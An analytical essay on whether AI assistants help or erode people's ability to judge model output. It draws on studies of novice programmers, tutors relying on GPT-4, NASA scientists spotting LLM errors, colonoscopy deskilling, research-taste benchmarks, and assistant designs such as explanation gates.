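Even after she makes the right repair, she needs to know how far to rely on the result. Nine is the maximum for an animal that lives out its full span and never misses a year. If a fifth of the animals die each year, about 72% of newborns reach 18 months, and the average newborn female will have about 0.72 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁸) ≈ 3.1 young. If she corrected the unit but then used nine as a forecast, she would still be wrong by a factor of about three.

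### Developers learning a new library

The most direct evidence on whether AI help affects error-finding comes from programming. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library that lets a program work on one task while another waits. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half could also ask a GPT-4o chat assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution.

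Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered the library's concepts, what pieces of code do, and debugging (finding and diagnosing errors). Shen and Tamkin chose these skills partly because people need them to supervise AI-written code.

The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.738 standard deviations, p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17%, although it is about 15 percentage points. With 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the true loss could be small or very large. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, though all its members finished both programs and four people in the other group did not.

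The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more errors to fix, typically three, compared with one for people with AI. Fixing some of these errors required some understanding of how the library works. For instance, Python gives a warning when a programmer calls one of Trio's functions without telling the program to wait for it. The explanation is plausible, but the breakdown by question type was exploratory and needs to be replicated.

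Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI into six patterns of use:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 |
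| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The table is weak evidence about how to use AI well, because the groups are tiny (the 86% comes from two people) and nobody assigned people to them. The four who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were also the slowest, so they may simply have found the tasks hardest.

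Weighted by the number of people, the averages come to about 51%, which puts the developers without AI at around 67%. This suggests the good news is limited, because the people who asked only conceptual questions learned about as much as those who had no assistant. Apart from the two at the top, there is little sign that having an assistant made anyone a better debugger.

The experiment has other limits. People took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how long the difference lasts. Shen and Tamkin told people to work as fast as they could and paid everyone a flat $150, which gave them little reason to learn the library. GPT-4o is now an old model, and coding agents do much more of the work than a chat assistant did. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to leave people with even less skill. That seems likely for someone who only reads the finished program, though a better model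 might also give better explanations.

The quiz also didn't require anyone to write a corrected program, and its score didn't account for how confident people were in their answers. The results are therefore evidence about how well people know a domain and find errors in it, but they provide little evidence about how well people can fix those errors or judge how sure to be.

### Tutors who doubted good advice

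Knowing how sure to be matters most when an assistant is usually right. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Praise had to be for a specific effort, so "Good job" didn't count. In some rounds, participants also saw GPT-4's verdict, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong on four of every 20 items.

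The study distinguishes over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. The table gives the share of judgements that people got wrong, separately for items where the AI was wrong and items where it was right. The columns without AI show how hard those items were for people working alone.

| Items | Tutors without AI | Tutors shown the AI's verdict | Non-tutors without AI | Non-tutors shown the AI's verdict |
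|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 52% | 66% | 54% | 76% |
| AI right | 25% | 21% | 22% | 13% |

People got about half of the first kind wrong without the AI, so much of the 66% and 76% error would have occurred anyway. Seeing a wrong verdict raised the error rate by 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for non-tutors, while seeing a right one lowered it by about 4 and 9 points. The AI influenced tutors less in both directions. If they had been better at telling good advice from bad, they would have resisted the wrong verdicts and still accepted the right ones.

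Because the AI was right four times out of five, following it paid. Averaged over every condition, the non-tutors got 74.7% of items right and the tutors 71.2%, and both did worse than the 80% they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI. This ranking depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the share of errors is

(1 − *a*) × over-reliance + *a* × under-reliance

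With the rates in the table, the two groups would do equally well when *a* is about 0.57. If the AI were less accurate than that, the tutors' stubbornness would be an advantage, as long as neither group changed its habits.

Chen, in *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, calls this a paradox of expertise and suggests that deep domain knowledge led the tutors to override the AI. A simpler reading is that the tutors had the confidence of experts but not the accuracy. Without AI, they scored 70% and the non-tutors 71%, so they had no measurable advantage in this task. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and everyone had just worked through the same training module on praise. The study is therefore weak evidence that real expertise interferes with using AI.

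A written explanation from the AI made people more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy didn't change significantly, and they took several seconds longer over each judgement. So an assistant that explains its output may persuade users more without making them better at judging that output.

Making people more sceptical has the same weakness. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) had 42 students use a small, error-prone language model during a course. Students who had to work out their own answer before consulting the model came to trust AI less than those with unrestricted use. But the researchers measured how much students said they would rely on AI, not whether they relied on it at the right times. The tutors would also have scored well on this measure.

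### Scientists checking answers about their own papers

One way to test whether domain knowledge is enough to judge an AI's answers is to have scientists judge answers about their own papers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, recruited ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. They then read an AI system's answers for the first time and commented aloud, first freely and then using a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors.

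Some of the scientists tested the system with questions that were part easy and part hard, and one wrote misleading questions to see whether it would accept their premises. All ten compared the answers with the papers and, without being prompted, found places where the system had misread their work.

Several of these errors would have been hard for anyone else to find. When asked what a diffractive optic is, the system listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion as the ways it works, but left out diffraction, the principle that gives the device its name. When asked how diffractive optics are made, it described their properties and uses instead. The scientist who had asked said that "none of it's wrong", but it didn't answer the question.

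Yet only one of the ten scientists set out to check whether the citations were real. When they used the checklist, which covered citations, many more found fabricated details (eight according to a table in the paper, five according to its text). Checking a reference takes no special knowledge of aeroacoustics, and these scientists could have done it more easily than almost anyone, but they apparently didn't know how language models tend to fail. They were also short of time, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues mention as another possible reason.

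The checklist always came second, so some of the improvement may be due to a second look. The study didn't include non-experts for comparison or count the errors that went unnoticed throughout. The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small and rather old model. A current model would probably invent fewer citations, but its failures would still have some pattern, and a user who didn't know that pattern would check the right places only by luck.

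Writers on AI in research mostly put domain knowledge first. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 articles published between 2022 and 2025 and groups the competencies they mention into eight categories. "Domain expertise and oversight of AI outputs" had the most mentions, with 123, and decisions about when to use AI came second, with 55. Knowledge of how AI works had only 16, although the review treats a lack of it as a risk.

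These figures measure how often people write about a competency, not how much it helps. Ribeiro and colleagues also added mentions found by human coders to those found by an AI tool without removing duplicates. The top category combines subject knowledge with scepticism and source-checking, which the NASA scientists show don't always occur together. The review does support the narrower point that researchers who don't know a subject are liable to accept plausible but flawed output. It doesn't show whether teaching them the subject would be enough to prevent this.

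### When the knowledge for checking comes from the assistant

The owl student has a more basic difficulty than the NASA scientists, because if everything she knows about owls came from the assistant, she has nothing to check its output against. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes the same problem for science as a whole, where people might come to need AI to explain the theories AI produced and would then have no obvious way to stop depending on it.

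Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of an assistant's claims are false. The student checks one of them with a second source, which always confirms true claims and confirms false ones with probability *r*. If the second source agrees, the chance that the claim is false is

0.1*r* ÷ (0.1*r* + 0.9)

A check is more useful the less likely it is to repeat the original mistake. If she asks the same assistant again, *r* might be 0.9, because whatever caused a mistake the first time will probably cause it again. Agreement then lowers the chance of error only from 10% to about 9%. With a source that would repeat the mistake only 5% of the time, agreement lowers the chance to about 0.5%.

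She can usually check facts against independent sources, such as a field guide, a database or a colleague. But a web page that somebody wrote with the same assistant isn't independent, and even independent sources can be wrong, as the Encyclopedia of Life was about the brook trout. People also have to make the effort to check, and most of the NASA scientists didn't check citations.

Verdicts from several models are less independent than they may seem. In the study of tutors' praise, Chen and colleagues combined three OpenAI models by majority vote. Accuracy rose from 88.4% for the best single model to 88.9%, or about one more correct verdict in 200. The models had the same instructions and presumably overlapped a good deal in training, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. Combining models from different companies might work better.

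She could also look for contradictions, which would catch the 103 young and requires no facts about the species. But this check misses errors that are consistent with the rest of the output. When one of the experts who helped develop the NASA checklist asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the abbreviation to "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", then discussed the wrong kind of sound source for that noise. Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that such explanations could look credible to a non-expert, since their parts fit together.

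Experiments are the best way to check an assistant's claims, because their results don't depend on the assistant. If the assistant attributes the owls' decline to traffic, counting the young in each brood can show that it is wrong. Running a program is a similar test that takes less effort, and it was how the developers without AI found their mistakes. But somebody has to think of counting broods instead of owls. An assistant could suggest the right test, but the student would then need some other reason to think the test was a good one.

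So a student can judge the assistant's output with much less knowledge than it would take to do the assistant's job. Dividing ten years by one birth a year, for example, is far easier than building the simulation. Omissions are the hardest errors to detect. In one of the NASA examples, an answer on the limitations of a modelling approach discussed its computing demands but left out the main limitation, that the number of combinations grows exponentially. Nothing in the answer was false or inconsistent, so a reader would have had to know already that something was missing.

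*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a paper on a method for training neural networks, illustrates what careful checking involves. An AI system wrote all of the paper except the section explaining how it did so. The human authors manually checked the theorem statements, the dependencies between proofs, the numerical summaries, the experimental logs and the claims of novelty, then asked other specialists to look for anything they had missed. A newcomer could work through the same list, but would have more trouble recognising a suspicious assumption in a theorem or a supposedly new result that was ten years old.

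### Illusions of understanding

People who can't judge an output may not realise that they can't. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI makes scientists vulnerable to three such mistakes. They may think they understand something more deeply than they do, for instance because a model predicts it with 97% accuracy. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And they may think the tools are neutral when they reflect the viewpoints of their developers and training data.

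Before there were chatbots, *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* used experiments by Frank Keil and his colleagues with ordinary people to argue that scientists overestimate how well they understand things. Messeri and Crockett add more recent findings that people say they understand a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understand it, and that they mistake what they can find on the internet for what they know. Students who answer test questions with AI also overestimate their own knowledge. These results make it quite likely that researchers using AI overestimate their understanding too, but most of the evidence doesn't come from researchers at work.

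Messeri and Crockett don't expect better models to help, and think more convincing ones could make things worse. This seems right about the illusion of understanding itself, since a fluent and accurate answer gives readers even less reason to test what they understand. But the illusion will usually do less harm when the answer is correct. Messeri and Crockett also accept that the risk may be low when people use AI for work they could have done themselves, such as writing code.

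The liveliest objections are to a broader 2026 paper by Shiffrin and colleagues, which claims that such illusions are a problem throughout science, with or without AI. *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* replies that Shiffrin and colleagues mistake the limits of individuals for failures of the whole system. No ecologist understands every instrument and statistical method she uses, and she doesn't need to if somebody else does and would notice a fault. *All illusions are wrong, but some are useful* goes further, arguing that theories need illusions, which harm science only when researchers become complacent.

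The first reply is weaker against Messeri and Crockett, because they also worry about the system. A community catches an individual's mistakes when its members make different ones. If they all consult the same assistant, a colleague's agreement adds little more evidence than asking the assistant again. The point about complacency is fair. But a researcher who knows her understanding is partial isn't under an illusion, and one who believes she already understands the owls has no particular reason to count the broods.

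*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) accepts that no one person holds scientific understanding, but argues that if a science lost human understanding altogether, its community could no longer direct or correct it. The requirement for understanding therefore falls on the group, so some members of a laboratory could rely on an assistant whose output they can't judge, as long as others can.

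Procedures can also help when researchers' own judgement is not enough. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that an institution may accept a polished AI-written interpretation as an achievement even when nobody involved overestimates it. Conversely, an overconfident researcher may do little harm if she has to label the output as a lead, list the counterexamples and state what would make her withdraw it.

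There is a little evidence on whether AI users know what they have missed. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers with AI rated their own learning lower than those without it, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. They seem to have judged their own learning fairly well, but they may have noticed the gaps only because they had just taken the quiz.

Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* offers a way to avoid depending on what people feel they understand. It treats one kind of understanding as skills that a person has learned and can use deliberately, like a radiologist's ability to see a tumour in an X-ray. On this account, AI increases this kind of understanding when people use it to build their own skills. Stuart cites research which found that ecologists often acquired such skills before anyone had written the method down. If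 judgement consists partly of such skills, an assistant can't supply all of it as text, however good its facts are.

The premise then becomes that an assistant improves judgement if using it exercises the skills that judgement requires. The evidence is that when an assistant supplies finished code, people get less practice at finding errors and become worse at it than they would have been. Whether the same happens when an assistant supplies facts is an open question. To test this, one group of students could build models with a species database and another without. Some weeks later, both groups would see a simulation in which an animal has 103 young, and the researchers would compare how well each group judges that result.

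## Where a general-purpose AI assistant differs from a scaffold

An AI assistant only partly resembles a scaffold. The last premise in the optimist's argument is that the resemblance is close enough for us to predict from the classroom research that people who use an assistant will become better judges of models. Some differences make that prediction less likely to come true, while others matter less than they seem to.

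### Where the facts come from

VERA takes a vole's lifespan from a record that anyone can look up, whereas a general-purpose assistant usually generates its answer anew. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) complain that language models' answers sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

Mistakes in a database are also easier to warn people about than mistakes made by an assistant. VERA gives every user the same wrong value, so an instructor who notices a mix-up between two species of trout can tell the whole class. An assistant's mistake may appear in only one student's conversation, in which case nobody will have warned her.

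This weakens the prediction, because novices will learn some false claims they can't trace. I expect the effect to be small, though. An assistant can suggest voles to a student who hasn't thought of them, which VERA's lookup can't do. She can also trace the assistant's claims if it links them to sources and she follows the links.

Better assistants will make fewer mistakes. This mostly helps, because they will mislead researchers less often, but researchers will also get much less practice at noticing that something is wrong. Suppose a researcher reads 20 of an assistant's claims every working day. If 10% of them are false, she sees ten false claims a week, but if 0.5% are false, she sees only one every two weeks.

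### Who builds the model

A VERA user normally has to choose the species, draw the arrows, run the simulation and interpret the curve. An AI assistant can do all of this in one reply.

This difference can reverse the prediction. The developers who could have an assistant write their code did worse on debugging questions afterwards than developers who had no assistant. But the prediction is no weaker for a student who asks the assistant only what owls eat and then draws her own model, because she is in much the same position as a VERA user.

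VERA's design leaves the modelling to the user, whereas with an assistant she has to decide again whether to do it herself every time she gets stuck. If she gets stuck ten times in a project, and each time there is a one-in-ten chance that she asks for the finished model, the chance that she asks for it at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Practice would probably also teach her the most when she is stuck.

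### Curves and explanations

In VERA, a student who forgets to give her sheep any grass sees them die out. The result follows from the model she drew, and she can't change it by rephrasing a question. A fluent explanation from an assistant doesn't confront her with her mistake in this way. A written explanation made the people who judged tutors' praise more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

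So the prediction is weaker for someone who only reads explanations. Assistants can now write and run simulations, so it needn't be weaker for someone who has the assistant run her own model and works out what the curve means before asking. The advantage of a simulation is also easy to exaggerate, because it only shows her what her assumptions imply, and both owl models passed that test.

### Who wants the skill

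The ecology instructor set the problem so that students would learn from it, and nobody in the class needed to know what would happen to the sheep. A researcher usually works on a problem because somebody wants the answer. If her assistant withheld it for her own good, she would probably switch to another assistant.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives a good example of learning without getting a result. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two positive cubes never add up to another cube, and likewise for every higher power. He started with cubes and looked at the gaps between them:

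- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Gaps between the cubes: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Gaps between those gaps: 12, 18, 24
- Gaps once more: 6, 6

He found by experiment that the *n*th powers always end in a constant row equal to *n*!, which is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 for cubes. He warns that he is partly reconstructing the story half a century later. He didn't prove the theorem, but he learned a lot. An assistant could have told him immediately that Euler had settled the case of cubes over 200 years earlier, and a boy who only wanted to know whether the claim was true could have stopped there.

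I think this difference weakens the prediction more than any other. A teacher uses the target skill to decide how much to help and when to stop. Without a target skill, even an assistant that adapts perfectly to its user will adapt to get the job done.

### Help that stays, and problems without answers

The prediction mostly holds even if the assistant is always available, since students also learned from scaffolds that never faded. Permanent availability probably affects motivation most, because people have less reason to learn something they can always ask for.

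The lack of a known answer is more serious. The instructor knew roughly what the sheep curves should look like, but nobody knows why the barn owls are disappearing from the student's district. If she settles on the wrong cause, she may never find out and so never learn from the mistake. A program can't estimate her skill from her answers either, because there are no known right answers to compare them with. This weakens the prediction for open research questions, but it matters less for the many parts of research that give quick feedback, such as whether code runs.

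### Skills that experts already have

Scaffolding theory deals with skills that people haven't formed yet. An experienced researcher has less to gain from a scaffold, and the expertise reversal effect suggests that it may even hinder her. The more important question for her is whether she will lose a skill she already has.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a camera examines the bowel. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen, and then used it on some dates but not others.

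The researchers compared the three months before the system arrived with the three months after. Their main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

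Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may miss more adenomas, and the new patients may have had fewer of them.

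The examinations with AI add to this suspicion. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, the doctors should have reached about 36% with AI, but they reached only 25.3%, below their rate before they had AI. A change in the patients would lower both of the later rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation that also fits the three percentages, which is that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had also got worse at working without it.

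The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Rates fell most at the centres where they started highest, as usually happens when an ordinary quarter follows an unusually good one.

Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. In a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who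 can rely on the AI to spot polyps may focus more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They think this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, and they asked for controlled trials. There is also contrary evidence from a study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes as a reassuring signal about colonoscopy with AI.

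Evidence on other professions is even thinner. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, searched for evidence of harm and collected more than 500 studies. The 22 recent studies of AI in their review all tested people on a single occasion, though two also had a part that lasted some weeks. It is therefore still unclear whether experienced researchers lose judgement by using AI. Scaffolding research can't settle the question because it was not designed to explain how people lose skills.

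### When the assistant is better than its user

An assistant may also be better than an expert at part of the expert's job. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared language models with 24 human experts at designing experiments for eight AI research tasks, each with a score to improve. The person or model decided which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it, while the same AI coding agent ran all the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

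Jaffe and Sherburn divided the computing time the best expert on each task needed to reach a given score by the time the model needed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

An assistant can be better than the researcher at designing experiments and still fit the scaffolding analogy, since the tutor with the wooden blocks was also better than the children. But the tutor expected the children to catch up. On TasteVal, the leading models' advantage in computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and no researcher improves that fast. If she can't catch up, learning to design experiments as well as the assistant isn't a realistic goal, but she could still aim to know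 when to overrule it.

TasteVal gives some clues about when that would be worthwhile. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated experiments to measure this. If a score varies by two points from run to run, a model that counts a one-point gain as progress may base its next five experiments on a chance result.

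The models also benefited from having a clear target. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, which is closer to how real research usually works, and the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the best expert's efficiency to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts always had the score, so they might have got worse without it too. If Opus 5.5 fell by the same proportion, it would be about level with experts who could see the score.

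TasteVal also did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving, and the evidence on that question is less favourable to them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while agreement among the researchers was an estimated 77%. This scoring favours humans, because a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

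*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this by running the experiments. AI agents proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, and each agent ranked its own proposals before another agent tried to carry them all out. The experiments that the agents ranked first were not clearly better than the ones they happened to write down first. However, three language models judged the value of the results, and human experts might have judged them differently.

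A researcher who overrules the assistant's choice of experiment because it looks odd will therefore probably waste computing time on average. She has much better reason to overrule it when it treats noise as progress or pursues a question that nobody needs answered. To rely on the assistant appropriately, then, she needs to know which kinds of decision it makes badly. This takes less skill than doing the whole job herself, but her knowledge will go out of date as the models change.

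### Understanding as the goal

The argument for human judgement so far has been that it catches mistakes, but some mathematicians value it for a different reason. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

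Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for new understanding, because a mathematician nearly always had to understand something new to solve it. Years of training likewise gave people both an answer and the ability to ask new questions. AI systems can now produce the answer without the new understanding or the ability to ask new questions.

On this view, even a perfectly reliable assistant could fail to do the job. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) considers a long proof that is verifiably correct but that nobody understands, including the people who prompted the AI to write it. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) similarly distinguishes a formal proof that a computer accepts from one that people can read, maintain and reuse.

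Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He points out that mathematicians have always used theorems they don't fully understand, so building on verified machine proofs gives them more tools without taking anything away. The other response, by M. Levent Doğan, agrees that understanding is the goal but finds it strange to blame machines when universities spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published.

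Doğan's point seems right to me, and it suggests a remedy. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that mathematicians receive academic credit for a "motivated explanation" of a result, much as they traditionally have for a new proof. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) similarly argues that a large number of AI results could improve understanding overall if mathematicians work to turn them into shared knowledge. The declaration warns that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground", but it offers no data to support this prediction.

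The argument is also weaker outside pure mathematics. An ecologist may want to understand barn owls out of curiosity, but the district mainly wants to keep its owls. Most people would be satisfied if an assistant could reliably tell them which fields to leave unmown. For them, human understanding is useful because the assistant might be wrong.

### Checking the assumptions and leaving the rest to a machine

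Perhaps people could judge only the assumptions of a scientific argument and let a machine check everything that follows from them. Medvedev and colleagues propose a way to do this with Lean, a program that mathematicians use to verify proofs. An AI agent turns a scientific question into a formal model and lists the model's assumptions. A human approves or rejects them, and Lean checks whether the conclusion follows from them.

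They tried this on four small problems, with two different agents working separately on each. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and a human had to read 16 to 97 of those lines.

One problem was to predict when a cup of coffee would cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. In a room at 20 °C, its temperature after *t* minutes is 20 + 70*e*^(−*kt*), where *k* depends on the cup. It therefore reaches 60 °C when

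*t* = ln(7/4) ÷ *k*

Lean can confirm this formula, but it can't measure *k*. One agent ignored the heat stored in the mug and got about 22 minutes. The other included it, differed in other ways too, and got 30 to 32 minutes. The human reviewers accepted both proofs. Each agent had chosen an imaginary cup, so both answers could be right, but anyone with a real cup would need to know which assumptions fit it.

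Estimating the number of fish in a lake is more like the owl example. One agent's average estimate was about 5,900 fish, but it fell to 2,800 if fish were assumed to be easier to detect and rose to 17,000 if harder. All three estimates can have a valid proof, so choosing between them takes knowledge of fish and of the people or instruments counting them.

Human judgement can therefore move to the assumptions, where domain knowledge is still necessary and becomes most of what the human contributes. The reviewers seem to have needed it even on these easy problems, since they took 27 reviews to accept eight proofs. Medvedev and colleagues say researchers will need "solid world models" for this work, as well as fluency in Lean or a similar language.

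Formal proofs do help a novice in one important way, by exposing some omissions. Both fish proofs had to state that eight species were present and no others. A formal model of the owls might have to state that only traffic affects the death rate and that nothing affects the number of young. A novice who reads this has a reason to ask whether it's true, even if she has never heard of voles. An ordinary paragraph from an assistant would probably leave the same assumption unstated.

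She would still need to find out what else affects the number of young. If she asks the assistant that wrote the proof, she is again checking the assistant against itself. Medvedev and colleagues also didn't test whether novices could spot a bad assumption, so the idea that this would help people who lack domain knowledge is a guess.

### The case that the analogy still holds

A defender of the analogy could reply that many of these differences also separate VERA from a real scaffold, since VERA's help neither fades nor adapts to the user. An AI assistant can ask a student what she has tried, give her a small hint and adjust the next hint to her answer, which is much closer to what the tutor with the wooden blocks did. The Middlebury students had an ordinary, unrestricted chatbot and still knew more a week later. On this view, a general-purpose assistant can be a scaffold for anyone who uses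 it as one, and the research on scaffolding can be used to predict what will happen to them.

In a classroom, the teacher chooses the problem, keeps the students working on it and gives them a reason to learn. A researcher using an AI assistant has to do all this herself, usually with a deadline. Scaffolding research may predict how much she would learn if she did, but not whether she will, and the Chinese homework records suggest that many people won't.

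Someone could also ask, as Pea did, why a researcher should practise working without a tool she will always have. Nguyen notes that finding the exact time and longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and that nobody regrets that atomic clocks and GPS have made it easy. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar comparison with calculators and autopilot.

I think permanent partnership is a legitimate goal for some kinds of work. A proof checked by Lean is like the forest ranger's rescaled tape, because people can trust every proof that one well-tested program accepts. Relying on it doesn't make anyone a worse scientist. The same is probably true of looking up lifespans and writing routine code when errors are easy to detect. TasteVal suggests that it may soon be true of designing experiments too, at least when there is a clear score to improve.

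The case is weaker for deciding which assumptions fit the world, whether a result is more than noise and which questions are worth asking. Some people, though not every user, need to be able to make these judgements without relying on the assistant. Some can now, including the experts in TasteVal and the endoscopists in Poland. They learned their judgement by doing work that assistants can now do for them, and people starting their careers today may have to learn it some other way.

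## How a research assistant could supply knowledge and preserve judgement

Designers could build assistants that leave part of the work to users so that they still get practice. Researchers tested several such designs in 2025 and 2026, mostly on people learning programming or mathematics. None of the tests involved modelling an ecosystem, but a tool like VERA could borrow from nearly all of the designs.

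### Explaining code before using it

One way to stop people from accepting work they don't understand is to make them explain it first. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested this with an "explanation gate". The 78 participants, students and recent graduates of short coding courses, knew some JavaScript but not React, a library for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build an app for choosing courses.

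A third of the participants had documentation but no AI, a third had free use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest had the same model behind the gate. To insert AI-written code, someone in the gated group first had to explain in a pop-up the code's causal logic and how it handled state updates (changes to the data the app keeps track of). GPT-4o graded the explanation from 1 to 5, and the code stayed locked until she scored at least 3. This took 2.4 attempts on average.

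Everyone then lost access to AI. Sankaranarayanan planted a bug in each person's app that made newly chosen courses vanish when the page reloaded, and gave people 30 minutes to fix it.

| Group | Average minutes spent building | Average score for the app | Failed to fix the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 | 65% | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| Unrestricted AI | 48 | 92% | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| AI with explanation gate | 65 | 89% | 10 of 26 (39%) |

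The gate added about 16 minutes, but people who had it still finished much sooner than those without AI. They were also far more likely to fix the bug than people with unrestricted AI, although the groups were small and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 14 to 63 percentage points. It is unclear whether the gate left people as capable as those who had worked without AI. The gated group's failure rate was 8 points higher, but the interval runs from 18 points lower to 33 points higher.

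The main weakness is that the gate and the test covered the same topic. The pop-up questions were about state updates, and the bug was a fault in how the app updated its state. One of the sample explanations used to calibrate the grader described the command that Sankaranarayanan later deleted to create the bug. Of the people with the gate who fixed the bug, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. So the gate may have given them a useful hint about one part of the program rather than a better understanding of the whole. A bug in another part would have been a fairer test.

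The people without AI ran out of time before finishing their apps, so they may not have been repairing quite the same thing as the others. The repair came right after the building, so the result doesn't show how long any benefit lasts.

Six people with unrestricted AI did fix the bug. They had asked for explanations about ten times as often as the 20 who failed, which suggests that some people don't need a gate.

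### Feedback on how people use the assistant

A gentler approach is to leave the assistant unrestricted and show people how they are using it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study of 704 adults in the UK in August 2026. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones alone. During practice, most had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer on request.

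After each practice problem, some people read a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice next time. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. Some got both the messages and the points, some got neither, and 146 people practised without AI.

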